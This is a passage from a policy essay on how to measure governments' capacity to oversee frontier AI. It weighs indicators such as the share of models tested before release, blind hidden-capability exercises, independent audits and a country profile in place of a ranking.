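Suppose developers release ten frontier models in a year. If Avia's evaluators finish testing six of them before launch, its coverage is 60%. If Borea has a larger institute but tests only two, its coverage is 20%, and publishing more strategies would not raise it. The index's makers would have to decide which models count as frontier, and a government with an interest in the result should not make that decision alone. They would also need a minimum standard for a test, such as several days of access with the safeguards off.

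A better index would also need to define access carefully. University of Oxford (2026) reports that Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told British parliamentarians that the question was whether the UK has "reliable, sovereign access to the frontier of artificial intelligence". That mainly concerns the ability to use advanced AI. A government could buy every official a subscription to the best models without having any right to examine the next one. An index that mixed the two kinds of access would again confuse using AI with overseeing it.

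The blind test is the only one of the four that measures whether evaluators are good at their work. Medical and chemical laboratories already do something similar when they analyse samples whose contents only the organisers know. AI safety institutes could take turns preparing a model with a hidden ability for the others to find. One team might find it in two days and another might miss it, a difference that counting staff or budgets wouldn't show. The test would be expensive, and a good result would apply only to the kind of danger the organisers had chosen.

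The number of real interventions would be a poor fifth indicator. A government that blocked no models last year may have been negligent or may have had nothing to block. An exercise avoids this ambiguity because every government faces the same invented finding. Awarding points for each intervention would also give officials a reason to intervene when they shouldn't.

### Secrecy, small numbers and short shelf life

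The biggest obstacle to a better index is a lack of information. According to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), governments that try to regulate AI often rely on voluntary disclosures and inconsistent reporting, so they can see little of what happens inside the systems. An index maker would see even less, because governments often keep their own test results confidential.

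A security-cleared auditor from a national audit office could confirm, without revealing the findings, that an institute tested six of ten models, for example, and did so with safeguards off. The index would then publish a checked number instead of the government's own claim. This works only in countries where the auditor is independent and the government agrees to the audit.

There are also very few countries to compare. Ranking only the eight with a relevant institution in the February 2025 safety index would suggest false precision, and a global ranking would be almost all zeros. For countries without a testing body, a more useful indicator would be whether they have an agreement to receive another government's test results, and how quickly those results arrive.

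An annual ranking would also go out of date quickly, as the 2026 changes in the UK, the United States and the EU show. GAO took almost two years to develop its framework, from June 2024 to May 2026. Indicators tied to current models, such as the share tested before release, would stay up to date longer than a record of which tools a country owns, but the index's makers would still need to update them several times a year and date each entry.

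### A profile instead of a rank

A profile would list each country's findings side by side without adding them up. For oversight, it would look much like the earlier comparison of the UK, the United States and the EU, with a date and a source for every entry. Readers could see which of the five parts a government lacks, whereas a weighted total can hide the gap.

UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments from 2024 to 2026 without ranking the countries or adding up their scores. It uses readiness to diagnose which conditions hold a country back once it is already using AI. UNDP carried out the assessments partly at governments' request, so it warns that they are not a representative sample. This approach suits a government that wants to fix its problems, but it doesn't let outsiders compare that government with others.

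Levy Yeyati proposes a compromise for Latin America, with a common core for all countries and extra modules that each government chooses to suit its priorities. By the 2026 version, he was calling it a scorecard instead of an index. The modules in the original proposal cover innovation, economic change, social resilience and development, so a module on frontier oversight would have to be added. It would also need different rules. Letting governments choose their modules makes sense when the aim is to help them learn, but a government with a frontier developer on its territory and no means of testing the developer's models would have good reason to leave that module out.

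A profile would attract less attention than a rank, because a table of powers and dates is harder to put in a headline than "up 14 places". Doing Business led governments around the world to change laws largely because it was a ranking. Publishers could keep some of that pressure by setting a minimum for each of the five parts of oversight capacity and reporting how many a government meets. Avia might meet three of the five and Borea four, and both would know which ones they had missed. Several countries could share the same result, which is more honest than separating them by a tenth of a point. Governments would still try to meet each minimum with as little effort as possible, so publishers would have to check, for example, that a testing team had tested something before giving credit for it.
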